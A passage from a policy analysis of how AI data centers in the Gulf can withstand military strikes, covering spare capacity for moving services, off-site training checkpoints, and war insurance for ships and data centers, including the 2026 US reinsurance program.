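Companies and governments would have to agree on who pays for these measures. Gekker and colleagues argue that hostile states pose threats that no single AI company can handle, and they call for public investment in security measures that companies cannot justify commercially. That is a good argument for public air defense, which protects a whole area, but a weaker one for subsidizing concrete or spare servers, because the company gets most of the benefit and can include the cost when it decides where to build.

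### Moving online services

Many online services can survive the loss of a data center if the operator has copies of the software and data elsewhere and enough spare machines to run them. An AI chatbot is fairly easy to move because the operator can load the same model onto chips in another region and redirect users there. Most users will barely notice the added delay.

If an operator expects to lose *k* of its *n* equal sites and needs the rest to carry the full load, it needs spare capacity equal to *k*/(*n* − *k*) of that load.

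| Number of sites | Sites lost | Extra capacity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 200% |
| 6 | 2 | 50% |

Cloud companies usually plan for accidents, which rarely disable two separate sites on the same day, but a military attack can easily do so. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reported that the March 1 strikes seriously impaired two of Amazon's three availability zones in the UAE. An operator with just enough spare capacity to cover the loss of one of three zones would have had a quarter of the spare capacity needed to cover the loss of two.

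Spare AI chips are expensive to leave idle, and they lose value as newer ones appear. An operator can reduce the waste by using them for work that can wait, such as experiments, and stopping that work in an emergency. Customers who wait until after an attack to look for spare machines take a bigger risk, because everyone else from the same region will be looking too.

Some services are hard to move regardless of cost. The law may require a bank or ministry to keep its records in the country, and a system that controls equipment may need a faster response than a distant data center can give. A host government that wants its agencies to run on a domestic AI campus would need to decide before a war whether their systems may run abroad during one. An agreement like Estonia's with Luxembourg could give those systems a place to run.

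### An interrupted training run

Training a large AI model is harder to move. Thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks or months and constantly exchange results, so developers usually keep them close together or connect them with very fast links. To resume training elsewhere, a developer needs another large cluster of suitable chips, which its owner is probably already using.

Developers protect a training run by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the other data needed to resume the run. If a machine fails, they restart from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since then. In a war, a missile that destroyed the building would also destroy any checkpoints stored there, and developers would lose all the work done since the last checkpoint kept elsewhere.

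This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips at $3 per chip per hour for a run that should take 90 days. The run costs $300,000 an hour, or $7.2 million a day. An attack destroys the site at the end of day 60. On average, the attack will come halfway between two copies.

| Copies kept at another site | Average work lost | Cost of repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Every 6 hours | 3 hours | $0.9 million |
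| Every day | 12 hours | $3.6 million |
| Every week | 3.5 days | $25.2 million |
| None | 60 days | $432 million |

If the developer regularly saves copies of the model during training, the work lost with the cluster would cost little compared with the full $648 million run. Delay is a bigger problem. Suppose the cluster is lost 60 days into a 90-day run, and the developer needs 30 days to find a replacement and can get only half as many chips. With a recent copy, the remaining 30 days of work take 60 days, so the model is about 60 days late. Without a copy, the developer has to repeat all 90 days of work at half speed and finishes 180 days late.

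These figures leave out the destroyed chips and buildings, which would probably cost far more than the lost work. They also depend on half as many chips doing exactly half as much work and on the software running unchanged on the new cluster.

Each copy kept elsewhere contains the model weights and gives spies another place to steal them. The developer can encrypt the copies and limit who holds the keys. Even so, it may hesitate to store its most valuable model in several countries, and a government might object for the same reason.

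Backup therefore works much better for the services that most of the public uses than for the large clusters that train new models. A host that wants to be a center for training has more reason to pay for air defense and hardening than one that wants only reliable online services and can rely partly on capacity abroad.

### War insurance for ships

Insurance can pay for losses that the other measures fail to prevent. Standard property and marine policies typically exclude war, so owners have to buy war cover separately, according to *Conflict and geopolitical instability*, a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Marine insurers have long experience of selling it, partly from the Tanker War.

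A shipowner usually pays a low annual rate for war cover and an additional premium to enter a dangerous area. If fighting breaks out, the insurer can send a cancellation notice. The old terms typically stay in force for another three to seven days, and the insurer then offers new ones at a higher price. Kiernan Green writes in *'The market is behaving as it should'* that many news reports in March 2026 mistook these notices for a withdrawal of cover.

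The World Economic Forum's *How war in the Middle East is turning governments into insurers* (2026) was more pessimistic, citing a JPMorgan estimate that 329 ships in the Gulf needed $352 billion of cover that private insurers were no longer providing. But in a survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in London, 88 percent of marine war insurers were still willing to insure ships against war. Insurers have an interest in defending their record, but they have also kept quoting prices, which supports their account.

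Those prices changed quickly. Lin (2026), in *War cover available for Hormuz trades but transit challenges remain*, and a later report by S&P Global both quoted Marcus Baker, an insurance broker at Marsh, on the additional premium:

| Time | Premium as a share of the ship's value |
|---|---|
| Before the war | 0.25% |
| Before the preliminary peace agreement of June 18, 2026 | 4.5–6% |
| Shortly after the agreement | 3–4% |
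| A few weeks before July 22 | 1–3% |
| July 22, after fighting resumed | 7.5–10% |

Lin quoted an insurance executive who put the insurance rate during the Tanker War at 5 to 7.5 percent of a ship's value. At 3 percent, the owner of a $100 million tanker pays $3 million for one voyage.

American links made insurance more expensive. Kiernan Green reported quotes of $10 million to $14 million to insure a very large oil tanker with American links for passage through the Strait of Hormuz. Insurers lose money if they misjudge these risks, so their prices are useful evidence that American links can attract attacks when the United States is already at war.

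Insurers have paid for large losses on the ships. By September they had received more than 70 war claims worth about $2 billion, according to a Lloyd's List editor quoted in gCaptain's *Iran War Oil Premium Evaporates as Global Crude Supplies Surge*. Higher premiums would offset some of that cost. Attacks later increased again, and ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026) found more reported attacks in October and November than in any earlier month of the war.

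### War insurance for data centers

Data center owners can also buy war insurance, but no longer nearly enough of it. Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, reported figures from Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon. Before the war, a $100 million policy against war and terrorism in the Middle East cost $250,000 a year. By April it cost $5 million, and the most coverage a developer could buy for a single property had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million.

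The price is high but not out of line with what shipowners pay. Insuring a tanker for two voyages at 3 percent each costs 6 percent of the ship's value, compared with 5 percent for a year of cover on a data center. But shipowners can insure a much larger share of their asset. Most ships that use the Strait of Hormuz are worth less than $100 million, and S&P Global put the market's capacity to insure a ship's hull at $2.5 billion to $3 billion. A $100 million policy would cover a third of 1 percent of the $30 billion first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. Full cover, if it were available, would cost $1.5 billion a year at April's price.

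Insurers can adjust their exposure less easily on land than at sea. Peiser estimated that they had about $50 billion of war policies in force in the Middle East at prices set before the risk rose. During the war, insurers could raise the price of ship cover, and shipowners could move their ships. Neither insurers nor owners could easily reduce the risk they had already taken on with data centers, so insurers had a strong reason to limit new cover.

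Very large data centers have outgrown the insurance market generally, not just for war risk, and up to half of a campus's value may be uninsured (Rosanes, 2026, *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates*).

Insurance on the building may not cover other losses. After the March strikes, Amazon gave customers credits that reportedly cost it $150 million, and Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* reported that insurance would not pay for them. A service credit may not make up for a small company's lost data or customers, so the company also needs to check its own policy.

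### Government backing since March 2026

The American government moved to insure ships within a week of the first strikes on Iran. On March 6 the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a government agency that supports private investment abroad, announced a $20 billion program to share insurers' losses. The program would apply "only to vessels for now", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Launches $20 Billion Reinsurance Plan to Ease Gulf Oil Trade* (2026). No later announcement appears to have extended it to data centers.

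The program later doubled to about $40 billion, half from DFC and half from the insurer Chubb and its partners, according to Maritime Professional's *DFC, Chubb Announce Additional Partners and Maritime Reinsurance Coverage*. Chubb (2026) said it would set prices, issue policies and handle claims for ships' hulls, liabilities and cargo. The US government would decide which ships were eligible.

Washington also tied the insurance to naval protection. The cover would start only if a convoy sailed, and owners had to buy it before their ships could join, according to PropertyCasualty360's *40b maritime reinsurance program stalled due to lack of convoys* (2026). An eligible owner would therefore gain access to American convoys by buying a policy, rather than by changing a ship's flag as a foreign owner had in 1987.

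By late April the program had stalled because there were no convoys. Insurers had enough capacity to run it, according to Schuler's *Chubb Says U.S. Hormuz Insurance Backstop Stalled* (2026). Shipowners mainly wanted protection for their crews, which a payment after an attack could not provide. By June American forces were sometimes escorting more than 20 ships a night, according to gCaptain's *US Ships Escort Oil Tankers Through Hormuz at Night, Burgum Says* (2026), but it is unclear whether those ships used the government's insurance.

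Private insurers meanwhile added capacity. In June, Chubb and several London insurers began offering up to $200 million of cover for a ship's hull and liabilities and another $200 million for its cargo. Five Hong Kong insurers had already set up a pool that pays Chinese shipowners up to $130 million, Dumaual (2026) reported. According to S&P Global, the International Union of Marine Insurance saw no reason for governments to intervene in a market that was working.

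The argument for government help is stronger for data centers than for ships, because private insurers offer data centers so little cover. But the risk is also harder to spread. DFC's program could insure many ships, which an attacker would have to hit one by one, while a single $30 billion data center project could use up three-quarters of a $40 billion program.

Cheap government insurance would carry the same moral hazard as free military protection. Washington could limit this by making the owner bear part of any loss and requiring hardening, backup capacity and off-site copies as conditions of cover. It would still have to decide which foreign data centers qualified, and even after a payout, the owner would lack the lost computing capacity until it could get new chips and rebuild.
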